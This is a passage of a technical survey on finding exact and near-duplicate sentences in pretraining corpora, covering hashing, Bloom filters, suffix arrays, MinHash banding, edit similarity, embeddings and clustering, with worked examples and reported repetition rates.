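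Whoever builds the filter must know roughly how many items it will hold. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) sizes its filter for 3 billion runs of 13 tokens. A filter built for a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a rate of nearly 6% if it received twice as many items as planned. A filter with a very low rate saves little memory over storing hashes. At one in a trillion, it needs 57.5 bits per sentence, nearly as many as a 64-bit hash, which also lets the program find the original sentence.

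Bloom filters are common in practice. According to *LSHBloom* (2024), the builders of the Dolma corpus used one to remove repeated paragraphs. *FLUX* (2026) reports using one across two Common Crawl crawls at once, and describes extending it to all 128 crawls as an open challenge. A filter can miss a duplicate if the hashed text differs between copies. The builders of RealNews used a filter on a hash of the first 100 characters of each article. Two sites carried the same Reuters story, but one copy began with a photo caption, so the hashes differed and both copies stayed in the corpus.

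### Sorting the text with a suffix array

A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Take the word "banana". It has six starting positions, and sorting them gives this list:

| Starting letter | Text from there to the end | Letters shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | – |
| 4 | ana | 1 |
| 2 | anana | 3 |
| 1 | banana | 0 |
| 5 | na | 0 |
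| 3 | nana | 2 |

The array is only the first column (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3). Texts that begin the same way are next to each other, so a program can find every repeat by comparing neighbours in the list. The longest repeat is "ana", which starts at letters 2 and 4. For a corpus, the units are usually tokens instead of letters, and the list has billions of rows.

Sorting the rows by comparing full texts would be slow, because some repeats are very long. Khan (2026) found a passage of 2.2 million tokens that occurs more than once in the deduplicated Pile. Khan's program, *Cascade*, builds suffix arrays on a graphics processor (GPU) by prefix doubling, which sorts the positions by their first few units and then doubles the length in each round. In "banana", the texts starting at letters 2 and 4 tie after two letters, since both begin with "an". To break the tie, the program compares the texts starting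 two letters later, at positions 4 and 6. The previous round already placed "a" before "ana", so "ana" must come before "anana". Because each round reuses the order from the last one, a passage of a million tokens needs only about 20 rounds.

### Lee's method and the 50-token threshold

Lee and colleagues used suffix arrays to remove repeated passages from the four datasets described earlier. They joined all the documents in a dataset into one sequence, built its suffix array, and recorded every pair of adjacent suffixes that began with the same 50 or more tokens. When two documents shared such a passage, they removed it from one of the documents. For large datasets, they built arrays for separate parts in parallel and merged them. Each part included the start of the next so that suffixes near the boundary would be sorted correctly.

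To choose the threshold, they measured how likely a passage of a given length is to occur elsewhere. Write T for the whole sequence of tokens and T[i, k] for the k tokens that start at position i. Then

m(k) = the probability, for a random position i, that some other position j has T[j, k] = T[i, k].

In "banana", five of the six letters occur more than once, so m(1) = 5/6. Four of the five adjacent pairs also occur more than once, so m(2) = 4/5. The three-letter runs are "ban", "ana", "nan" and "ana", so m(3) = 1/2. No four-letter run repeats, so m(4) = 0. As k grows, m(k) falls or stays level, apart from small effects at the end of the text, because every repeated run contains shorter repeated runs.

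Lee and colleagues plotted m(k) for their datasets and found that the curves bend at about 10 tokens, below which matches are common. They then read a sample of 25-token matches, found no accidental ones, and doubled the length to 50 tokens to leave a large margin for error.

*Cascade* gives a rough measure of m(16) for larger collections, because its first round sorts positions by their first 16 tokens. Khan reports that the share of positions still tied after this round is 12% for C4, 14% for Wikipedia articles in 20 languages, 18% for arXiv papers and 77% for code from GitHub. These figures slightly understate m(16), since the program settles some ties early.

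The share of tokens that lie in repeated passages is higher than m(k), because m(k) counts only starting points. If a 60-token passage occurs twice, each copy has 11 starting points for a 50-token match, but all 60 tokens are in repeated text. Lee and colleagues report the share of tokens for each dataset, so their percentages are not values of m(50).

A threshold of 50 tokens suits the aim of removing text that somebody has certainly copied, but it misses most repeated single sentences. In LM1B, the average sentence has 32 tokens and nine in ten are too short to match, so if another corpus contained a copy of every LM1B sentence, each surrounded by different text, the method would find at most a tenth of them. It would probably find a smaller share of the repeated sentences in a real corpus, which tend to be shorter. The closing formula of EU regulations is well under 50 tokens, so the method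 would find its copies only where enough of the neighbouring text also matched.

A suffix array works just as well with a threshold of 25 tokens, the length at which Lee and colleagues saw no accidental matches. The search could then detect repeats of many ordinary sentences. At 10 tokens or fewer, the program would report many common phrases along with the copied text.

### What large counts cost

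In 2021, Lee and colleagues needed nearly 12 hours on a 96-core machine, or about 1,000 processor-hours, to build a 1.5 TB suffix array for the 350 GB of text in C4. Finding and removing the repeats then took less than an hour. The whole text had to fit in memory, but the array could stay on disk.

In 2026, Khan built an array for C4 in 23 minutes on a server with one GPU and 1 TB of main memory. On the same server, Infini-gram, a widely used tool for searching corpora, took 104 minutes using only the CPUs. For the Pile, the times were 37 and 134 minutes. Repetition also slows construction, since the program has to read further to tell similar passages apart. Infini-gram took 113 minutes for 64 billion tokens of GitHub code, longer than for the 198 billion tokens of C4.

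Corpus size is still a limit. Khan estimates that a trillion tokens need 2 TB for the text and 5 TB for the array, and that his server could handle about 420 billion tokens in one piece. The largest pretraining corpora are over ten times that size. Infini-gram's developers took about two days to index 1.4 trillion tokens and had to split the corpus into shards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Index SLM Technical Report*, which describes small Chinese and English models from the video company Bilibili, that they extended Lee's software to search a whole corpus without a memory limit. They do not say how long a search takes.

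Hashing costs much less. *Olmo 3* describes hashing each document in the same run that filtered 252.6 billion web pages. The run took 1,030 hours of rented machine time and cost about $11,300, mostly for the filtering. Because hashing is much cheaper than searching for near-duplicates, the developers removed identical documents first, even though the near-duplicate search would have found them too.

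Hashing every sentence creates more records than hashing every document, but still a manageable number. If sentences average 25 tokens, a trillion tokens contain 40 billion sentences. Storing a 16-byte hash and an 8-byte location for each sentence takes about 1 TB, compared with 7 TB for a suffix array and the text it indexes.

### Why counting in parts misses repeats

A program that searches each shard separately, as most large suffix-array searches do, misses any repeat whose copies are in different shards.

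Wang and colleagues worked out how large the effect is. Suppose that a sentence has C copies and that a builder assigns each copy at random to one of N shards. Choose any copy. Each of the other C − 1 copies has a probability of 1 − 1/N of being in a different shard, so the probability that the chosen copy has no twin in its own shard is

(1 − 1/N)^(C−1).

The table gives the percentage of copies that look like single occurrences.

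| Copies in the corpus | 10 shards | 100 shards | 1,000 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 91% | 99.1% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% |

Counting repeats separately within each shard finds the most common notices but misses nearly all sentences with only a few copies. In one corpus, Wang's team found 57.1% of the text in repeated sentences, including 23.9% in sentences with two to four copies and 16.5% in sentences with five to 20. Counting the same sentences within 100 random shards would have reduced the 57.1% to about 20% at most.

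Adding up the shards' results gives the right S, but D and U come out too high. A sentence with 50 copies appears in 39.5 of the 100 shards on average, and each of those shards counts it as a separate distinct sentence, so the total includes 10.5 surplus copies instead of 49. For a sentence with two copies, the program finds the surplus copy one time in a hundred. Wang and colleagues later base a retention rule on the formula because it keeps more copies of rarer repeats.

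Real shards are rarely random, which can make the error larger or smaller. If a builder puts all the pages of a website in the same shard, the program will find every copy of that site's privacy notice. If each shard is a separate crawl, the program will miss repeats of pages that Common Crawl copied once per crawl. *Olmo 3* reports that, for whole documents, searching within each crawl removed 24% of the documents, while hashing removed 67% in total. Searching one crawl at a time found little more than a third of the extra copies.

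*DataComp-LM* (2024) reports a similar result for near-duplicates. The researchers recreated RefinedWeb, a web corpus, and removed repeated text within each of 16 shards separately. A search for near-duplicate documents across the whole result then marked 45% of the documents for removal. The same search removed 0% of the official RefinedWeb, whose builders seem to have processed it in one piece.

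One remedy is to compare the shards two at a time. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) describes doing this to find near-duplicate documents in a corpus of Scandinavian and Icelandic text. The builders' machines could handle 80 GB at once, so they cut the text into 40 GB shards and searched every pair. This compares every shard with every other, but it takes many more searches. Splitting 400 GB into ten shards makes 45 pairs to search, whereas five separate 80 GB searches would cover all the text once. The builders also had to link the results, because one document might match a second in one search and a third in another.

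Hashing avoids the problem because a program can divide the records by hash instead of by document. Each machine or bucket still handles only part of the corpus but has every copy of the sentences it handles.

### Counting in a sample

A 1% random sample of a corpus is like one shard out of 100, so the same formula applies. A sampled sentence has a 99% chance of being the only copy in the sample if the corpus contains two copies, and a 61% chance if it contains 50. If every sentence in a corpus occurred exactly twice, the repeated-occurrence share would be 100%, but a 1% sample would give about 1%. Sampling whole documents gives the same result when the copies are in different documents.

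A better approach is to sample by hash, reading the whole corpus but keeping only the records whose hashes end in, say, 00. This selects about 1% of the distinct sentences, along with all their copies. S, D and U all shrink to about a hundredth of their true values, so the shares stay about right. The recurring share is very stable because the sample from a large corpus still contains millions of distinct sentences. The surplus share is less stable because all the copies of a notice that appears 1.8 million times are either in the sample or out of it. The builder can repeat the count with a different hash ending to see how much the result changes.

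Another option is to draw sentences at random and look each one up in an index of the whole corpus, such as a suffix array. The fraction with another copy estimates the repeated-occurrence share. If the true share is 30%, a sample of 100,000 sentences will usually give a figure within 0.3 percentage points of it. The lookup has to match whole sentences, because a search for "I don't know" will also find "I don't know why". Inserting a marker at every sentence boundary before building the index, and including the markers in each search, prevents this.

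### Choosing between hashing and suffix arrays

| | Hashing whole sentences | Suffix array with a 50-token threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it finds | Repeated sentences of any length | Repeated passages of 50 tokens or more, wherever they start |
| What it misses | Repeats that cover only part of a sentence | Shorter repeats, and any with copies in different shards |
| What it depends on | The sentence splitter and normalisation | The threshold, the tokens and the shards |
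| Storage for a trillion tokens | About 1 TB | About 7 TB |

Hashing is the better way to measure the shares defined in the previous section because it counts sentences directly, has no minimum length, and can cover the whole corpus with modest compute. However, it misses a repeat if a single word has changed or a sentence boundary is badly placed.

A suffix array does not depend on sentence boundaries. Li and colleagues found a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl, and they could identify it only by searching for repeated substrings. Because a menu has no full stop, a sentence splitter would probably have joined it to the surrounding text, which differed from page to page.

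Wang and colleagues ran both methods on the same text, about a trillion tokens of educational web pages from which they had already removed near-duplicate documents. A suffix-array search within shards removed 7% of the tokens. Hashing, which kept one copy of each repeated piece, removed 21%. The hashing run could remove more because it covered the whole corpus, accepted pieces shorter than 50 tokens, and treated pieces that differed only in their numbers as identical. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

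Builders can use a suffix array to check a hash count. After hashing the whole corpus, they can build an array for one shard and list the long repeated passages that contain sentences with a hash count of one. The array will find the common repeats but not most of the rare ones. Reading a few dozen of these passages should show whether the splitter is cutting in the wrong places or the normalisation is too strict.

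## Finding sentences that are almost the same

Hashing treats two sentences as different if a single word has changed. Weissman, Ayhan and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Duplicate and Contradictory Information in Wikipedia*, found nearly the same 38-word sentence, about when the Great Plains toad leaves its burrow, in the toad's article and in a list of Montana's amphibians and reptiles. One copy has "usually at night" and the other "only at night". Somebody almost certainly copied one from the other, but an exact count would record them as two sentences that each occur once. To find such pairs, a program needs a measure of similarity and a way to apply it without comparing every sentence with every other.

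### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

Most tools treat a text as a set of shingles, which are short runs of consecutive words or characters. With two-word shingles, "We use cookies on this site" gives "we use", "use cookies", "cookies on", "on this" and "this site". "We use cookies on our site" gives the same first three, then "on our" and "our site".

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number found in either:

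J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The cookie sentences share three of their seven distinct shingles, so J = 3/7, or about 0.43. J ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Longer shingles preserve more of the word order, but replacing a single word then changes more of them.

### MinHash

Wikipedia had 135.8 million English sentences when Weissman's team studied it, which makes about 9 × 10^15 pairs. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder described in 1997, replaces each set of shingles with a short list of numbers that a program can compare quickly:

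1. A hash function gives every shingle a number that is effectively random.
2. The program keeps only the smallest number for each sentence.
3. It repeats this with other hash functions. The list of smallest numbers is the sentence's signature.

Suppose three hash functions give the cookie shingles these numbers:

| Shingle | Sentence | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we use | both | 61 | 12 | 55 |
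| use cookies | both | 24 | 70 | 38 |
| cookies on | both | 83 | 49 | 9 |
| on this | "this site" | 47 | 66 | 71 |
| this site | "this site" | 90 | 35 | 26 |
| on our | "our site" | 15 | 81 | 44 |
| our site | "our site" | 72 | 28 | 93 |

The "this site" sentence has the signature (24, 12, 9), and the "our site" sentence has (15, 12, 9). The signatures agree in two of three places.

Under any one hash function, each of the seven shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two sentences have the same minimum if that shingle is one of the three they share, and different minimums if it is one of the four that appear in only one sentence. The chance of agreement is therefore 3/7, the Jaccard similarity, and the fraction of places where two signatures agree estimates that similarity. The three hashes used here gave an estimate of 0.67 instead of 0.43. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues,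 2026) uses 112 hashes, which usually brings the estimate within about 0.05 of the true value.

Storing 112 hashes at four bytes each takes 448 bytes, which is much smaller than a long document but several times the size of an ordinary sentence.

### Finding candidates with bands

Comparing every pair of signatures would still take far too long, so programs use locality-sensitive hashing. They cut each signature into M bands of K numbers and hash each band. Two sentences become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band. This groups likely matches, just as ordinary hashing groups identical sentences.

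If two sentences have a similarity of s, they agree on all K numbers of a given band with probability s^K. They fail in every band with probability (1 − s^K)^M, so the chance that they become a candidate pair is

1 − (1 − s^K)^M.

With K = M = 10, the chance of finding a pair is about 99% at s = 0.9, 68% at s = 0.8 and 1% at s = 0.5. The curve is steep around s = (1/M)^(1/K), which is 0.79 for these settings, where the chance is roughly 65%. A tool's "threshold" is often this point, in which case the tool misses about a third of the pairs exactly at its threshold.

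Corpus builders choose quite different band settings. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, uses 14 bands of 8 hashes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, uses 8 bands of 8. Lee and colleagues use 450 bands of 20, or 9,000 hashes per text.

| Settings | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bands of 10 (Weissman and colleagues) | 1% | 25% | 68% | 99% |
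| 8 bands of 8 (*Wieszcz-XIX*) | 3% | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| 14 bands of 8 (*FineWeb2*) | 5% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) | 0.04% | 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

A candidate pair may not be a near-duplicate, so it needs checking. Lee et al. calculated the actual Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and kept only those above 0.8.

### Why document settings fail on sentences

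The usual settings for documents use shingles of five words. A 500-word document has 496 of them. Changing one word in the middle replaces five shingles, so the old and new versions share 491 out of 501, a similarity of 0.98. Any of the settings in the table would identify the two versions as near-duplicates.

A ten-word sentence has six five-word shingles, and five of them contain its fifth word. Changing that word leaves the original and edited sentences with one shingle in common out of 11, a Jaccard similarity of 0.09. With 14 bands of 8 MinHash values, the chance that the two sentences match is about one in 15 million.

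If two n-word sentences differ in one word, with at least four words on either side of it, the Jaccard similarity of their five-word shingles is (n − 9)/(n + 1). This reaches 0.5 at 19 words and 0.8 only at 49 words, which is longer than most sentences. Changes near the ends of a sentence lower the similarity less. In a ten-word sentence, changing the last word gives a similarity of 0.71, while changing the fifth gives 0.09. Sentences of four words or fewer have no five-word shingles, so they can't be compared this way.

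Lee's team used their settings for documents on LM1B, whose entries are single sentences. Their example of a match is the pair of sentences about a move to California that differ only by a comma. If the program had counted the comma as a word, the pair would have had a similarity of 0.55 and a 0.3% chance of becoming a candidate. The program presumably ignored punctuation, which would make the two sentences identical. If so, the 4.86% near-duplicate rate for LM1B probably consists mostly of sentences that match exactly after light clean-up, and misses most pairs that differ by a word.

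### Measures that suit sentences

Consider the sentence "The judge on Monday granted the request for more time." Replacing "granted" with "approved" hardly changes the meaning, while replacing it with "denied" reverses it. Several measures score the two changes like this:

| Measure | "approved" | "denied" |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, five-word shingles | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Jaccard, three-word shingles | 0.45 | 0.45 |
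| Jaccard, 12-character shingles | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Jaccard, 5-character shingles | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Edit similarity, by word | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The measures lower in the table are better at detecting that the sentences are nearly the same, but none of them distinguishes a paraphrase from a contradiction. The sentence with "denied" even scores slightly higher on character shingles than the one with "approved", because the shorter word adds fewer new shingles.

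**Character shingles** help because a sentence has many more characters than words, so changing one word changes a smaller fraction of its shingles. Weissman's team chose 12 characters after some hand tuning, partly because shingles of that length cross word boundaries and so capture some of the word order. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which combines several multilingual web datasets, uses 5. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) reports that, in trial and error on Harvard Library's scanned books, 7 characters gave the fewest false matches, such as matches between volumes in different languages.

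The bands have to change as well. The "granted" and "approved" sentences have a similarity of 0.68 on 5-character shingles, and 10 bands of 10 would catch them only 20% of the time. Cutting the same 100 numbers into 25 bands of 4 raises the chance to 99.8%. However, these bands also turn 80% of the pairs with a similarity of 0.5 into candidates, so the program has to check many more pairs.

False matches from character shingles tend to be different sentences that contain the same long name. Weissman's team found two fragments that begin with the 65-character name of an American army institute for infectious diseases. One goes on to mention a microbiologist, and the other the institute's history. The sentence splitter had cut them at "Bruce E." and "U.S.", so the name made up a large part of each.

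**Edit similarity** is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

EditSim(x, y) = 1 − EditDistance(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

Word-level edit similarity is one minus the number of word edits divided by the sentence length. Changing one word in a ten-word sentence gives a score of 0.9 wherever the change falls, whereas shingle overlap depends on the changed word's position. Moving a phrase lowers the score more. "On Monday the judge granted the request" and "The judge granted the request on Monday" contain the same seven words but score only 0.43, because turning one into the other takes two deletions and two insertions.

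Edit distance is slow to compute, so builders apply it only to candidate pairs. Lee's team kept pairs with an edit similarity above 0.8. The AI developer Reflection also uses MinHash to propose pairs and token-level edit distance to check them, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). To save time, Reflection skips the check for some very repetitive clusters and very long documents, accepting some false matches as a result.

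The typical false match is a pair that differs in one word that changes the meaning. "The drug is approved for use in children" and "The drug is not approved for use in children" score 0.89. Texts that share a template also score highly. Lee's team found two parking advertisements almost exactly at the 0.8 threshold, one for parking near a restaurant named Pop Tacos and one for parking near Il Sole. Matches like these are useful to a corpus builder removing low-value text, but they are false matches for someone counting copies of the same statement.

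Replacing numbers with a placeholder turns sentences that differ only in their numbers into exact duplicates. Wikipedia's articles on Swiss villages use a template for sentences that begin, for example, "Of the agricultural land 40.4% is used for growing crops" and then give percentages for pastures and orchards. In Weissman's examples, the sentences for Gondiswil and Kleindietwil differ in all three numbers, so their similarity on five-word shingles is 0.15. After a program replaces the numbers, ordinary hashing finds them with no extra computation.

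Names are harder to replace with placeholders, because a program first has to recognise them. Capital letters help in English, although every sentence also starts with one. They help less in German, which capitalises all nouns. Replacing names also merges sentences that state different facts. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of Italy" both become "NAME is the capital of NAME".

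Replacing numbers with placeholders can make contradictory sentences match. Weissman's team found two articles with otherwise matching sentences, one describing Bulgaria as a nation of 7 million people and the other as a nation of 4.5 million. A milder rule changes each digit to a zero, so "9 May" and "8 May" match but "9 May" and "10 May" do not.

**Sentence embeddings** can find paraphrases that share few words. A neural network learns to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

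Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) used embeddings in *Rewrite the News* to trace how the Slovenian Press Agency reuses foreign reports in its English articles. They dropped the agency's sentences that had seven tokens or fewer or no verb, then compared the rest with every sentence that 15 foreign agencies had sent the same day, in seven languages. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.6 as a match.

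This gave 8,432 matching pairs. In 4,428 of them (53%), the Slovenian article was older than the agency's copy of the foreign one, so the foreign sentence could not have been its source, and the researchers discarded the pair. Two reporters who cover the same event will write sentences with similar meanings even if neither has seen the other's work. Some of the remaining matches are probably accidental too, since comparing dates only catches accidental matches in which the Slovenian article came first.

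Embeddings also have trouble distinguishing paraphrases from sentences that are on the same subject but mean different things. Kuntur's team tested their method on 1,000 pairs from a collection of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, and the average similarity was above 0.7 for both kinds. At a threshold of 0.6, the method would match most pairs of both kinds.

Running a neural network over every sentence takes a lot of computation, so builders usually start by removing duplicates that are easier to find. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a model for manufacturing text, used MinHash first and then clustered the remaining documents' embeddings to limit the number of vector comparisons. Together the two steps removed about 80% of the documents. Embeddings are more useful for removing redundant documents, where builders may want to discard paraphrases, than for counting repeated sentences.

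### Near-duplicate sentences in Wikipedia

Weissman's study is a rare example of near-duplicate matching designed for sentences. The team used a simple rule to split a July 2013 copy of English Wikipedia, with 10.2 million articles, into 135.8 million sentences. They kept sentences with 75 to 600 shingles of 12 characters, or roughly 86 to 611 characters. For each one, the program calculated 20 MinHash values and built 10 signatures, each from 10 of the 20 values chosen at random. Sentences that shared a signature went into the same cluster. The run took about 25 minutes on 128 processor cores.

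It found 1.15 million clusters containing 3.50 million sentence occurrences from 1.09 million articles. About 99% of the clusters have ten sentences or fewer, but the larger clusters contain about a quarter of the occurrences, and the largest has over 40,000.

The clusters cover 2.6% of the sentences in Wikipedia. Keeping one sentence from each would remove 2.35 million occurrences, a surplus share of 1.7%. The team reports that the clusters contain 2.36 million distinct sentences, so exact matching would have removed only 1.14 million of those occurrences, about half. Both shares would be higher among sentences of the length the team searched, because the total of 135.8 million includes the shorter ones it discarded.

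To find out what the clusters contained, the researchers read and classified a random sample of 2,094.

| Type | Clusters | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 948 | 45.3% | The same sentence in "Professional organizing" and "Professional organizer" |
| Template | 632 | 30.2% | Farmland percentages for Swiss villages |
| Copyediting | 283 | 13.5% | The toad's "usually" and "only" |
| Factual drift | 121 | 5.8% | Bulgaria's 7 million and 4.5 million people |
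| Reference | 7 | 0.3% | The same book cited in two styles |
| Other | 103 | 4.9% | Fragments that share an institute's name |

The published table lists 2.9% for "other", which must be an error, since 103 is 4.9% of 2,094. The team counts all the remaining categories as correct matches, so the method's precision was about 95%.

Factual drift usually starts with a copied sentence. An editor later updates one copy, for example when a taller building opens or a death toll rises, and the other copy becomes outdated. Choosing at random which near-duplicate to remove would sometimes keep the outdated one.

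The method missed more near-duplicates than the team estimated. They chose settings for which the formula gives a 99% chance of a match at a similarity of 0.9. The formula assumes that every signature uses fresh hash values, but their ten signatures reuse the same 20. If two of those 20 values differ between a pair of sentences, most signatures contain at least one of the two and so don't match. Assuming that each signature uses ten different values, the chance of a match is about 82% at a similarity of 0.9 and 45% at 0.8, compared with the formula's 99% and 68%.

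The program was even more likely to miss near-duplicates when sentences were short. Replacing one six-letter word in the shortest sentences the team kept lowers the similarity to 0.63, which gives less than a 10% chance of a match. Identical sentences always match, so they are probably over-represented among the clusters, and the true proportion of exact copies among Wikipedia's near-duplicates is likely lower than the 45.3% the program found.

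### How matches become clusters

Matching produces pairs or small groups of sentences, and most programs merge those that have a sentence in common, usually with a method called union-find. Each sentence starts as its own "head". When two sentences match, the program makes the head of one group point to the head of the other, so both groups have the same head. After one pass through the matches, sentences with the same head form a cluster.

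Chains of matches can join sentences that are very different. In this example, each sentence differs from the one before it by a single word, so each neighbouring pair has an edit similarity of 0.9:

- The judge on Monday granted the request for more time.
- The judge on Monday granted the request for more money.
- The judge on Monday denied the request for more money.
- The board on Monday denied the request for more money.
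- The board on Friday denied the request for more money.

Union-find can put five sentences in one cluster because each closely matches the next, even though the first and last score only 0.6, well below a threshold of 0.8. Checking each pair before merging does not prevent this, because the adjacent sentences are good matches. A single false match can do even more damage, since it merges two whole clusters.

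Sentences built from a template are especially prone to chaining. The two Swiss sentences have a similarity of about 0.43 on 12-character shingles, so by the formula they have only a 0.2% chance of matching directly. They are probably in the same cluster because the template describes many other villages, and a sentence joins the cluster if it matches any one of those. Weissman's team also looked at a few of the largest clusters by hand and often found several groups of identical sentences in one cluster, each group a near-duplicate of the others.

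Chains merge clusters, and each merger reduces the number of clusters by one, which raises the surplus share. A builder can measure the effect by comparing each sentence in a cluster with the copy that will be kept and counting those whose similarity to it is below the threshold. The builder can then return those sentences to the corpus or cluster them again under a stricter rule.

In *PUFFER*, Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) avoid building these clusters because common boilerplate would make some of them enormous. Within each new dataset, their program groups documents separately for each band, keeps the earliest document in every group and removes the others. The result depends on the order of the documents. Suppose A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. If B comes last, the program removes only B. If the order is A, B, C, it removes B because B matches A, then removes C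 because C matches B, even though B has already been removed.

### Checking a matching tool

The simplest check is to read a sample of matches. Weissman's sample of 2,094 clusters is large enough to estimate the share of false clusters at about 4% to 6%. It is much less informative about large clusters, which are only 1% of the total, so the sample would have included about 20 of them. Those clusters hold a quarter of the occurrences, so a second sample drawn by occurrence would be useful, since about a quarter of it would come from them. Reading matches close to the threshold is also useful, as most errors are there.

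Measuring how many near-duplicates a tool misses requires pairs already known to be near-duplicates, because the missed pairs don't appear among its matches. One option is to take a few thousand sentences, change a word, a number or the punctuation in each, and count how many of the altered copies the tool finds. The test should include both small and large changes. Yang and colleagues tested their system on artificial data in which the near-duplicates had a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs had none. This is a fair test of their index, but it leaves out the difficult cases in between.

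Another option is to compare every pair in a small sample. Bore and colleagues did this for 3 million web documents in five days, using MinHash signatures and a threshold of 0.7. A standard program with bands took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates, while several alternatives found between 51% and 82%. They also ran a simpler test on one of the alternatives, searching its index for documents they had just added. It returned the right document for only 4.19% of them, which revealed a serious fault without labelled pairs.

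In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of Armenian news. They removed punctuation and changed digits to zeros, then removed near-duplicates using five-word shingles and 14 bands of 8 hashes, aiming for a similarity threshold of 0.72. They chose a lower threshold because reprinted news stories often differ more than copied web pages do.

They then ran NVIDIA's NeMo-Curator on the same 5.82 million documents, with the same bands but shingles of 30 characters. Their own program flagged 22.4% of the documents for removal and NeMo-Curator flagged 23.5%. Similar totals could hide different choices, so the team also compared the two programs on a sample of 100,000 documents:

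- They made the same decision about 99.2% of the documents.
- NeMo-Curator reproduced 71.9% of the clusters exactly.
- Clusters that both programs found had a median similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for clusters that only one found.

The 99.2% is high largely because most documents have no near-duplicate and both programs leave them alone. The cluster figure is a stricter test, and it shows that two sound programs can disagree about more than a quarter of the groups. The similarity figures explain most of the disagreement. Whether a pair around or below the threshold matches depends partly on chance, so different hashes give different results.

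Arakelyan's team compared their program with a third one on a 1% sample, and theirs had already flagged 430 of the 449 duplicates the third one found. They also applied their settings to a Russian collection from the same crawler, where they removed only 0.9% of the documents. If their program had been flagging many unrelated texts, the Russian figure would probably have been high too, so the 22.4% seems to reflect how much Armenian news sites copy from each other.

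All these programs can miss the same near-duplicates. *Wieszcz-XIX* notes that a clean transcription of a book and a scanned copy in old spelling share few shingles, so literal matching misses the pair. Comparing two programs that both use shingles would not reveal the error, because both would make it.

### Memory use and growing corpora

Near-duplicate matching needs much more storage than exact matching, because a program has to record every band of every text. *LSHBloom* estimates that a conventional index for 5 billion documents would take up 23 TB. It replaces the index with one Bloom filter for each band, and marks a document as a duplicate if any of its bands is already in the corresponding filter. On 39 million scientific documents and abstracts, this method used 0.6% of the conventional index's disk space and ran almost three times as fast. *LSHBloom* estimates that it would take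 up 54 times less space for several billion documents. The filters add false matches, but at a rate as low as one in 100,000.

Corpora keep growing, and builders have to check each new batch against everything already there. Bloom filters are awkward for this because builders must choose the filter's size in advance.

Yang and colleagues, at the AI company Zyphra, store the hashed bands as sorted lists on disk. Their program looks up each new band by binary search and periodically merges old lists to limit how many it has to check. With 16 bands of 8 bytes, this takes 128 bytes per document, compared with about 6.5 KB for the conventional index they tested. The conventional index exceeded a 900 GiB memory limit after 174 million documents. The new program indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours, excluding the time to compute the signatures, and Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion.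 Because each list is labeled with its dataset, a builder can withdraw a dataset later, for instance after a legal complaint.

Bore and colleagues instead link each document to similar ones in a graph. To check a new document, their program follows these links towards the most similar documents, so it examines only a small part of the corpus. On 30 million documents, it found 94% to 97% of the near-duplicates that the standard program found, and ran up to eight times as fast. If the standard program missed 8% of the true near-duplicates, as it did in the five-day test, their program probably found 86% to 90% of them.

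Most of this work is on documents, but a corpus has far more sentences. For the 40 billion sentences in a trillion tokens, the conventional index would need 260 TB and Zyphra's lists about 5 TB, which is five times the storage for exact hashing. The lists and the Bloom filters record only that a band has appeared before, not where, so a program cannot find the earlier sentence and check the match by edit similarity. Storing an 8-byte location with every band would allow this check but would double the lists to about 10 TB.

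## How much text repeats on the web and in the news

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published the most direct recent count of repeated sentences in web text, made after removing near-duplicate documents. The table gives the share of the text, by length, in sentences and in lines with a given number of copies.

| Copies in the corpus | Sentences | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 54.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 23.9% | 21.8% |
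| 5 to 20 | 16.5% | 12.9% |
| More than 20 | 16.7% | 11.1% |

Repeated sentences make up 57.1% of the text, and repeated lines make up 45.8%. Sentences with two to four copies account for 42% of the repeated text, and those with more than 20 copies account for 29%. Sentences and lines differ most above 20 copies, where repeated sentences make up one and a half times as much text as repeated lines. This is probably because a copyright notice often shares a line with a site's name or address.

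Wang's team also read samples of the repeats. Those with many copies were mostly page templates, navigation menus, copyright and licence statements, advertisements and software-generated messages. Those with few copies were more mixed, and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations, reposted material and passages kept from one version of a text to the next. The team did not publish counts for each kind, so these descriptions are only a rough guide.

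*K2-V2* describes a similar pattern for whole documents. Small clusters of near-duplicates typically contained versions of one page that its owner kept editing, such as a staff list that changed over the years. Clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually contained disclaimers or terms and conditions that companies reuse on many sites.

Wang's team replaced numbers with placeholders before matching sentences, which raises the repeated share, probably most in the top band, where templates are common. The shares are weighted by length, and short sentences repeat more often than long ones, so the share of sentence occurrences that are repeated is probably above 57.1%.

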